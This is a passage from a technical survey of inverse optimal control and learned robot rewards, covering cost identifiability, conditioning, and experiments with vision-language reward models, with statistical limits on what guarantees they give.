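If there are as many commands as state variables, only $\Delta P=0$ qualifies, so the data determine $Q$. With fewer commands, the data never determine a $Q$ that penalises every direction. For the six-joint arm, 21 of the 78 entries remain free. Even with as many commands as state variables, uniqueness depends on the assumed form of the cost. On the rail, shaping by $x^2$ would lead to the same behaviour, but it would add terms in $xu$ and $u^2$ that the form $qx^2+u^2$ rules out.

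A finite time horizon can remove the ambiguity. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) proves that the sequence of closed-loop matrices determines $Q$ if the task has at least $n+2$ time points for $n$ state variables, $R$ is the identity and there is no terminal cost. In the trolley example, shaping would then leave a term that depends on the final position, so the controller would act differently near the end. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) studies how to recover $Q$, $R$ and the terminal cost when the learner already knows the gain.

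### Estimating the gain from noisy recordings

Zhang and Ringh accept the ambiguity in $Q$ and aim to recover the gain. Their estimator uses the fact that, for the true $Q$ and $P$,

$$x^\top Qx+u^\top u+(Ax+Bu)^\top P(Ax+Bu)-x^\top Px\ \ge\ 0$$

for every state and command, with equality when the command is optimal. The program considers all pairs $(Q,P)$ that satisfy the inequality everywhere and picks the pair with the lowest average of the left side over the recordings. The term $u^\top u$ doesn't depend on $Q$ or $P$, so the program can drop it, and the learner needs recordings only of the states.

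The problem is convex, and its size doesn't grow with the number of recordings. Zhang and Ringh prove that the estimated gain converges in probability to the true one, even if random disturbances push the robot and its sensors are noisy. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the estimated $Q$ may converge to any cost that yields the true gain. The learner must know $A$, $B$ and the covariances of both kinds of noise, because the convex program subtracts the noise's contribution from the average.

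### Controllers that keep replanning

Many robots use receding-horizon control, in which they plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first command and then plan again. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) show that long recordings of such a controller can contain little information. Without linear terms in the cost, the policy for $n$ state variables and $m$ commands is a matrix of $mn$ numbers, so the data can't determine more than $mn$ unknowns. Once the learner has exact commands at some states, it can predict the command at any linear combination of those states, so observing the combination adds no information.

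Outside these combinations, the prediction error is at most the distance from them times the error in the gain. A user can't calculate this bound without knowing the expert's gain.

The experiment by Jin and colleagues had two state variables and one command, so the policy contained two numbers while $Q$ had three unknown entries. Even with exact data, the inferred $Q$ was off by about 11% of its size. They then shortened the planning horizon and compared predicted commands with true ones at 1,000 new states. The table gives the mean error when the learner had exact recordings of a ten-step planner.

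| Method | New horizon of 4 | New horizon of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied gain | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| Cost inferred as if from one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Cost inferred from the replanning model | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The wrong cost predicted the changed behaviour much better than the copied gain did. With 5% noise in the recorded commands, the two cost-based methods had similar errors at the two-step horizon (0.34 and 0.35).

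### Unknown dynamics and poorly conditioned data

If the learner doesn't know $A$ and $B$, data generated under a constant gain can be insufficient to identify them. In the rail example, the learner observes $x'=0.382x$ and $u=-0.618x$. The true law $x'=x+u$ fits these data, but so does $x'=2x+2.618u$, under which the learner would infer $q=0.146$ instead of 1.

With a deadline, the gain changes over time, which can reveal the dynamics. If the robot has ten commands and no terminal cost, its gain stays near 0.618 for most of the run and then drops to 0.6, 0.5 and 0. At a gain of 0.5, $x'=0.5x$ under the true law and $x'=0.69x$ under the false one. But by then the robot is at only 0.05% of its starting distance, so slight sensor noise could hide the difference.

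Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, measure such problems with three conditioning indices.

| Index | What it measures | Typical reason for a low value |
|---|---|---|
| $c_X$ | How well the recorded runs cover every direction of the state | The runs are too similar, or all states have shrunk towards zero |
| $c_{AB}$ | How much the gain varies over time for every combination of commands | The gain is almost constant |
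| $c_{QRH}$ | How strongly a change in the cost would violate the optimality conditions | Different costs lead to almost the same gain |

If all three are positive, noise-free recordings determine the dynamics and the cost. The theorem also assumes that the overall scale of $R$ is fixed and that the terminal cost is a known multiple of $Q$. Without some restriction on the terminal cost, shaping could move cost between $Q$ and the terminal term and leave the behaviour unchanged.

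With noisy data, Yu and Ni bound the errors at each stage, and the bounds grow rapidly as an index, $c_X$, approaches zero. In the bound on the gain error, the term for errors in the recorded commands grows as $1/c_X$ and the term for errors in the recorded states as $1/c_X^2$. If two runs start from the states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $c_X$ is 1 at the start, and the gain error caused by a command error is no larger than the command error. If the runs start from $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, $c_X$ falls to 0.005 and the gain error can be 14 times the command error. The bound allows a factor of about 1,100 in this case, so it is useful as a warning of large errors but too loose to estimate their size.

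Yu and Ni's method estimates the indices along with the cost, so a user can check them before trusting the result. If the gain varies too little, Yu and Ni suggest using only the part of the run where it varies, or combining runs with different deadlines or terminal costs. They also prove that the whole method is consistent.

In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) treat unknown dynamics as a convex problem and prove that their solver converges at a rate of $1/k$ after $k$ iterations, so doubling the iterations halves the bound on its error.

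### Closed-loop stability

A controller optimized for the wrong cost can still be stable. If $A$ and $B$ are exact and any deviation eventually adds to the cost, standard theory guarantees that the optimal infinite-horizon controller is stable. In the rail example, every positive $q$ gives an optimal gain between 0 and 1, but any gain between 0 and 2 is stable. A gain of 1.2 is therefore stable but not optimal for any positive $q$.

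*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) combines inverse optimality and stability in one convex program. If the system's matrices $A$ and $B$ match those in the program's constraints, any feasible solution gives a controller that stabilises the system and is optimal for the recovered cost.

Zhang and Ringh's consistency theorem implies that the probability that the estimated gain stabilises the true system approaches 1 as the number of recordings grows, because small errors in the gain can't destabilise a stable system. The theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of recordings. Their constraints even allow $Q=P=0$, which makes the gain zero, so the robot does nothing.

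An error in the dynamics can matter more than an error in the cost. If the robot's motor is $b$ times as strong as the designer assumed, the distance is multiplied by $1-bk$ at each step. With a gain of 0.618, the robot remains stable as long as $b$ is below 3.2, but with the gain for $q=100$ the limit is 2.0. Yu and Ni's bounds on the estimated dynamics could help check whether a controller remains stable, but their main results don't include a stability guarantee for a controller designed from the estimates.

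Jin and colleagues don't prove stability either, and under receding-horizon control, even knowing the exact cost and dynamics doesn't guarantee it. On the slope, where $x'=2x+u$, a robot with $q=1$ that plans only one step ahead uses a gain of 1 and stays at the same distance from the dock. With $q=0.9$, its distance grows by 5% per step. It would reach the dock with the same cost if it planned far enough ahead.

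## What happens on simulated and physical robots

A robot that learns from camera images meets few of the theorems' conditions. Its reward often comes from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and can estimate how much of a task the robot has completed. The table compares the theorems' usual assumptions with the actual conditions in such a system.

| Assumption | What the robot system supplies | Can a developer check it? |
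|---|---|---|
| Known features | A network computes features from images, which may not show how firmly the gripper holds an object | Partly, by looking for scenes that look alike but end differently |
| Linear reward | A network with billions of weights | The developer knows the network's form, but not whether any setting of its weights gives the true reward |
| Correct behavioural model | Labels from timestamps, human scores or another model's judgement | Partly, by asking people to relabel a sample |
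| Coverage | Mostly successful demonstrations, although a policy often fails while it learns | Only after training, by comparing the new policy's behaviour with the data |
| Exact planning | Minutes or hours of training, usually on top of an existing policy | No, because nobody knows the best possible return |
| Fixed dynamics | Parts that wear, and objects and cameras that people move | Partly, by repeating tests over time |

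### Training a second policy on the same reward

Most experiments, including Zeng and colleagues' main MuJoCo tests, score the policy that was trained alongside the reward. That policy can do well even if the reward is wrong in states it no longer visits. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test, which freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and measures the new policy's return under the true reward.

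McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The first policy produced the clips for comparison, and a program labelled them by sampling answers from the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so the behavioural model was exactly right. The dynamics didn't change, and the true reward was essentially linear. They varied how long the first policy trained, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

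Longer training raised the first policy's returns but lowered those of the new policies. After 8 million steps, the clips were mostly of good running, while the 1-million-step clips covered a wider range of quality. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward fitted good running too closely and so guided a new policy poorly, since a new policy runs badly at first. The experiment met most of the other assumptions, so poor coverage is a likely cause, though the network's training may also have contributed.

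A second experiment shows the mechanism more directly. A simulated agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the first policy rarely visited the outer one. A single reward network sometimes gave high scores to places in the outer room, and many new policies went there and earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one. Averaging helps because the networks seldom give accidental high scores to the same places. In this small environment, training the first policy for longer did not significantly increase the failures, so the HalfCheetah result may not hold everywhere.

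In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) also trained policies from scratch on a learned reward in simulated manipulation tasks. They collected both expert and random behaviour to improve coverage, and took labels from the simulator's own reward. Their model ranked pairs of scenes with more than 80% accuracy when the true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the reward range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because a held object and one that has just slipped can look almost the same. The policies learned tasks that were in the reward model's training data, so this is an easier test than learning from human feedback about an unknown reward.

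*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of the retraining test on a physical robot arm. Its system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and the objects. A language model writes a short program that turns the points' positions into a progress score, and a search procedure tunes the program's constants to fit five demonstrations. Xu and colleagues then froze the reward for opening a box, changed the scene and trained a new policy for 30 minutes. The table compares successes in 20 trials for FLORA and ReWiND, an earlier reward model trained on robot videos.

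| Change to the scene | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by almost 45° | 2 | 15 |
| New box 1 | 0 | 18 |
| New box 2 | 0 | 17 |

Training on a sparse success signal alone produced no successes in any row. FLORA's reward therefore transferred well to new appearances and positions. But the new boxes had the same kind of hinge, so the test gives little evidence about transfer to new dynamics.

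Reward accuracy in simulation did not predict which change would lower the physical robot's success rate most. In simulation, the rank correlation between FLORA's scores and the true scores was 0.80 in the original tasks. It fell to 0.67 with a turned camera, 0.57 with moved objects and 0.53 with altered objects. The turned camera reduced the correlation least, but it gave the lowest success rate on the physical robot. The comparison is rough because the simulated tasks were different and the camera turned by only 30°.

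Xu and colleagues add their score to the sparse success signal as potential shaping and prove that errors in the score can't change the optimal policy, though they can still slow training. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the success signal, which came from a classifier on the physical robot. It also assumes that the task never ends. If an episode stops after $N$ steps, shaping adds $\gamma^N$ times the final potential to the return, which can favour an attempt that ends near the goal without reaching it. To prevent this, the program must set the final potential to zero or keep estimating later rewards as if the episode continued.

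### Vision-language models as judges of progress

FLORA needs a new reward program for each task. A general model that can judge any task from a video would save this work. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model received an instruction and a video and rated the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). A person had checked the reference rating for every video.

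The best model was RoboReward 8B, which the team trained for this purpose, with an average error of 0.665 points. The average error was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The weakest model had an error of 1.607. All the general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't show what newer ones can do.

Errors varied widely around these averages, depending on the robot and task. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one pick-and-place dataset and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. Its training data had 2,384 examples from the first source and only 161 from the second, so poor coverage may partly explain the gap. But its error was only 0.49 on a source with 97 training examples, so the number of examples doesn't fully explain the differences.

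Large robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues made some from successful videos. They paired a video with an instruction that it doesn't fulfil, or cut the video off before the robot had finished. When they trained their smaller model without these artificial failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The training data still included real failures from one type of robot, and the model's error on that robot hardly changed, so the model learned little from one robot's failures about failures on others.

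Some scoring mistakes could teach a robot the wrong behaviour. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. It also gave full marks to a robot holding a toy monkey above a towel, although the task was to put the toy on the towel. A policy trained on such scores can learn to hold the toy above the towel without putting it down.

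### Whether accuracy predicts success

Lee and colleagues first tested this in simulation. They saved versions of a reward model at different stages of training, measured each version's error, and used it to train policies in three manipulation tasks. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83. They then used two reward models to train a physical robot arm and ran 20 trials of each policy.

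| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Move toy monkey | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Human success labels | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate model produced the better policy in both tasks, but with only two learned rewards, the two rankings could easily match by chance. There were also few trials. Ten successes in 20 give a standard 95% interval of 27% to 73% for the true success rate.

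Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, found a much weaker relationship in November 2026. They started from Robometer, a reward model whose developers trained it partly on comparisons between attempts, and adapted it with examples of failure from four sources:

- an operator guiding the robot's arm through a failed attempt;
- the robot's own policy;
- videos of people failing at the task by hand;
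- a simulated copy of the scene.

The original model and the four adapted ones each provided the reward for training policies for three tasks on a physical arm, with 20 trials per policy. Across the 15 pairs of reward and task, policy success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward ranked recorded attempts and 0.24 with how well it detected success. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. If the 15 pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the ranking correlation runs from about $-0.14$ to 0.76.

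This result may differ from the simulated one because the two tests covered different ranges of rewards. Lee and colleagues included barely trained models, which are easy to tell from good ones. In the November study, the only reward that scored badly on both measures was the original Robometer on the cup-stacking task. It also produced the worst policy, with the robot's success rate falling from 45% before training to 5% afterwards. Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Offline scores identified this broken reward but couldn't reliably rank the better ones.

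All four kinds of failure data raised average success across the three tasks, from 40% with the original reward to between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones. However, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that adding more failures could make the reward worse. Ten attempts per task by the robot's own policy improved Robometer's offline scores, but twenty made them worse than with no adaptation. Sample-complexity theorems assume that the program finds the best fit to the data and that the data match the situations in the test. Either assumption could have failed here, because training ran longer when there were more data and the recorded attempts came from a different policy than the test attempts.

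The choice of accuracy measure can reverse the order of two models. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations on 976 attempts by unfamiliar robots, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Robometer scored 0.655 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.465. But *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and RoboReward 8B did better, with 0.230 against Robometer's 0.366. The two tests used different videos, but they also measured different things. A score that is always 0.3 too high ranks every attempt correctly and still has an error of 0.3. Distances such as STARC ignore harmless differences like this one, but they require a true reward for comparison.

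### Keeping a human success signal

Huang and colleagues' model, RynnValue, predicts how many seconds remain until the robot completes its task. Timestamps supply the labels, so the team could train it on more than 7,000 hours of video without asking people to score progress. But elapsed time and progress rise together in a successful video, so a network can fit the labels by counting frames instead of using their content. To prevent this, the team shuffled the frames in half of the training examples. Without shuffling, the model's rank correlation fell from 0.704 to 0.159.

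The same problem appeared in FLORA on a smaller scale. When Xu and colleagues replaced its program with a neural network, the score tracked the progress of successful attempts slightly better, but its rank correlation across successes and failures fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Successful demonstrations alone left the reward for failures largely undetermined.

Huang and colleagues tested RynnValue on a physical two-armed robot. They used the negative predicted time as a potential and added the shaping terms to a sparse reward of $-1$ per step until success. Operators judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The team kept the sparse reward because the model's predictions may be noisy, while the human labels are reliable. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

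| Task | Offline: sparse only | Offline: with Robometer | Offline: with RynnValue | Online: sparse only | Online: with Robometer | Online: with RynnValue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread in basket | 70% | 80% | 100% | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Serve steak with spatula | 20% | 80% | 90% | 45% | 45% | 75% |
| Put box in drawer | 0% | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 70% |
| Carry box with both arms | 0% | 45% | 50% | 70% | 65% | 100% |

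Offline training used recorded attempts, and online training let the robot practise. Their columns aren't directly comparable because the two methods used different starting policies and, for three tasks, different object placements.

RynnValue ranked attempts more accurately than Robometer and also produced the better policy in all eight comparisons. This supports a link between accuracy and success, but the evidence again comes from only two learned rewards. The average online gain was 20 percentage points even though the rank correlations differed by only 0.05, so the accuracy gap is a poor predictor of how large the benefit will be.

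Online practice on the drawer task raised the policy's success rate only from 50% to 65% or 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the cameras, whose images may look the same whether the grip is firm or weak. This breaks the assumption that the features contain everything relevant to the reward, and more videos from the same cameras wouldn't fix the problem.

The drawer task also shows that how a reward is used affects how much its errors matter. Using RynnValue to remove poor segments from a shared set of demonstrations raised average success over the four tasks from 35% to 42.5%, but lowered success on the drawer task from 40% to zero. When the same model served as a shaping potential in offline training, it helped the robot reach 90% on that task. The two experiments used different training methods, so the difference may have other causes. Still, shaping keeps the human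 success signal, which can correct the model's errors, while a filter that discards useful examples has no such correction.

A human success signal isn't enough by itself, since the reward that made the cup-stacking robot worse also included one. Other ways of adding a progress score lack the protection that potential shaping gives. Fang and colleagues give the robot a reward of $-1$ plus the predicted progress at each step, and remove the penalty when it completes the task. Ignoring discounting, ten steps at a score of 0.2 total $-8$, while thirty steps at 0.9 total $-3$. The robot may therefore prefer a slow route with high progress scores to a quick one with low scores. The method still helped in their physical tests, raising success from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. With ten trials per policy, these gains are two and three extra successes.

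### Updating the reward during training

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses poor coverage by learning the reward from the policy's own attempts. Its model predicts the probability that the current attempt will succeed, given everything the robot has seen so far. The probability at each step equals the average of its possible values one step later. If half of all similar attempts lead to a scene with a 90% chance of success and the other half to one with a 30% chance, the current value is 60%. Training can therefore work backwards from final success labels, without anyone scoring the intermediate steps.

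Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct probability if the data are unlimited, the model can represent any answer, and it receives the whole history. In practice, the model receives only a short window of recent images. The probability also depends on the policy that made the attempts. A half-closed gripper may mean likely failure for an unskilled policy but likely success for a skilled one, so the reward goes out of date as the robot improves.

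The team therefore updated the reward with new attempts during training. On physical robots, this raised success rates by 20% to 26% over the starting policies. Under unfamiliar conditions, the gain was 35% to 36% over the starting policies and 15% to 20% over a fixed reward. These results support the idea that labels should come from the current policy's behaviour. They don't show that the final reward would pass McKinney and colleagues' test, because a new policy would start with behaviour that the latest updates may no longer cover.

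### Route planning as a contrast

Inverse reinforcement learning faces fewer obstacles on a road map, which has a finite number of places and turns, and where the result of each turn is known apart from matters such as traffic. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the method to hundreds of millions of states and demonstrated trips. The paper describes this as the largest published study of the method in a real-world setting at the time. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16% to 24% globally.

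Planning remained difficult even with known dynamics. Deterministic planners, which look for a single best route, need less computation than policies that allow for random choices, but they are less robust. The paper's algorithm adjusts the balance between the two by changing how far ahead it plans. It also compresses the road graph and splits the work by region.

If the learner had to discover the dynamics, the data needed to estimate the whole feasible set would grow with the square of the number of states, which is $10^{16}$ for 100 million states. A known map removes that requirement and makes one of the earlier guarantees practical. For a fixed candidate reward, a shortest-path program can find the best route for each trip and calculate how far the driver's route falls short. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million independent trips that the learner didn't train on are enough to estimate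 the average shortfall to within 0.14% of its possible range, with 95% confidence.

This would measure how well the reward explains drivers' choices. It wouldn't limit how bad a recommended route could be under drivers' true preferences, because their choices also have no shortfall under a reward of zero everywhere. The reported improvement of 16% to 24% measures performance and doesn't bound regret either.

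### Whether any bound is small enough to act on

None of these systems has a theoretical limit on its true loss that a developer could rely on. The proofs for FLORA and for Wu and colleagues' method contain no error figure, and the general bounds are too loose when measured errors are put into them.

RoboReward 8B has an average error of 0.665 on a scale where the largest possible loss is 4. If its error never exceeded 0.665, the loss would be at most 1.33, a third of the largest possible loss. But individual errors can be much larger than the average. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a closed drawer 5 points instead of 1, the error was 4. For an error that large, the same bound is 8, twice the largest possible loss. Tang and colleagues' bound instead multiplies the root-mean-square error, which is at least 0.665 for RoboReward 8B, by the square root of a coverage factor. If that factor is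 above about 9 for both the trained policy and the best one, this bound also exceeds 4.

Testing the finished policy gives a more useful number. If a robot opens a box in 20 out of 20 independent trials, its true success rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. Showing a success rate of at least 99% would take 299 successes in a row. This guarantee does not depend on assumptions about features, human behaviour or coverage of the training data. It requires that the policy stop changing, that the trials resemble actual use and that someone can judge success reliably. It also applies only to that policy, so a developer who trains a new one on the same reward has to test again.
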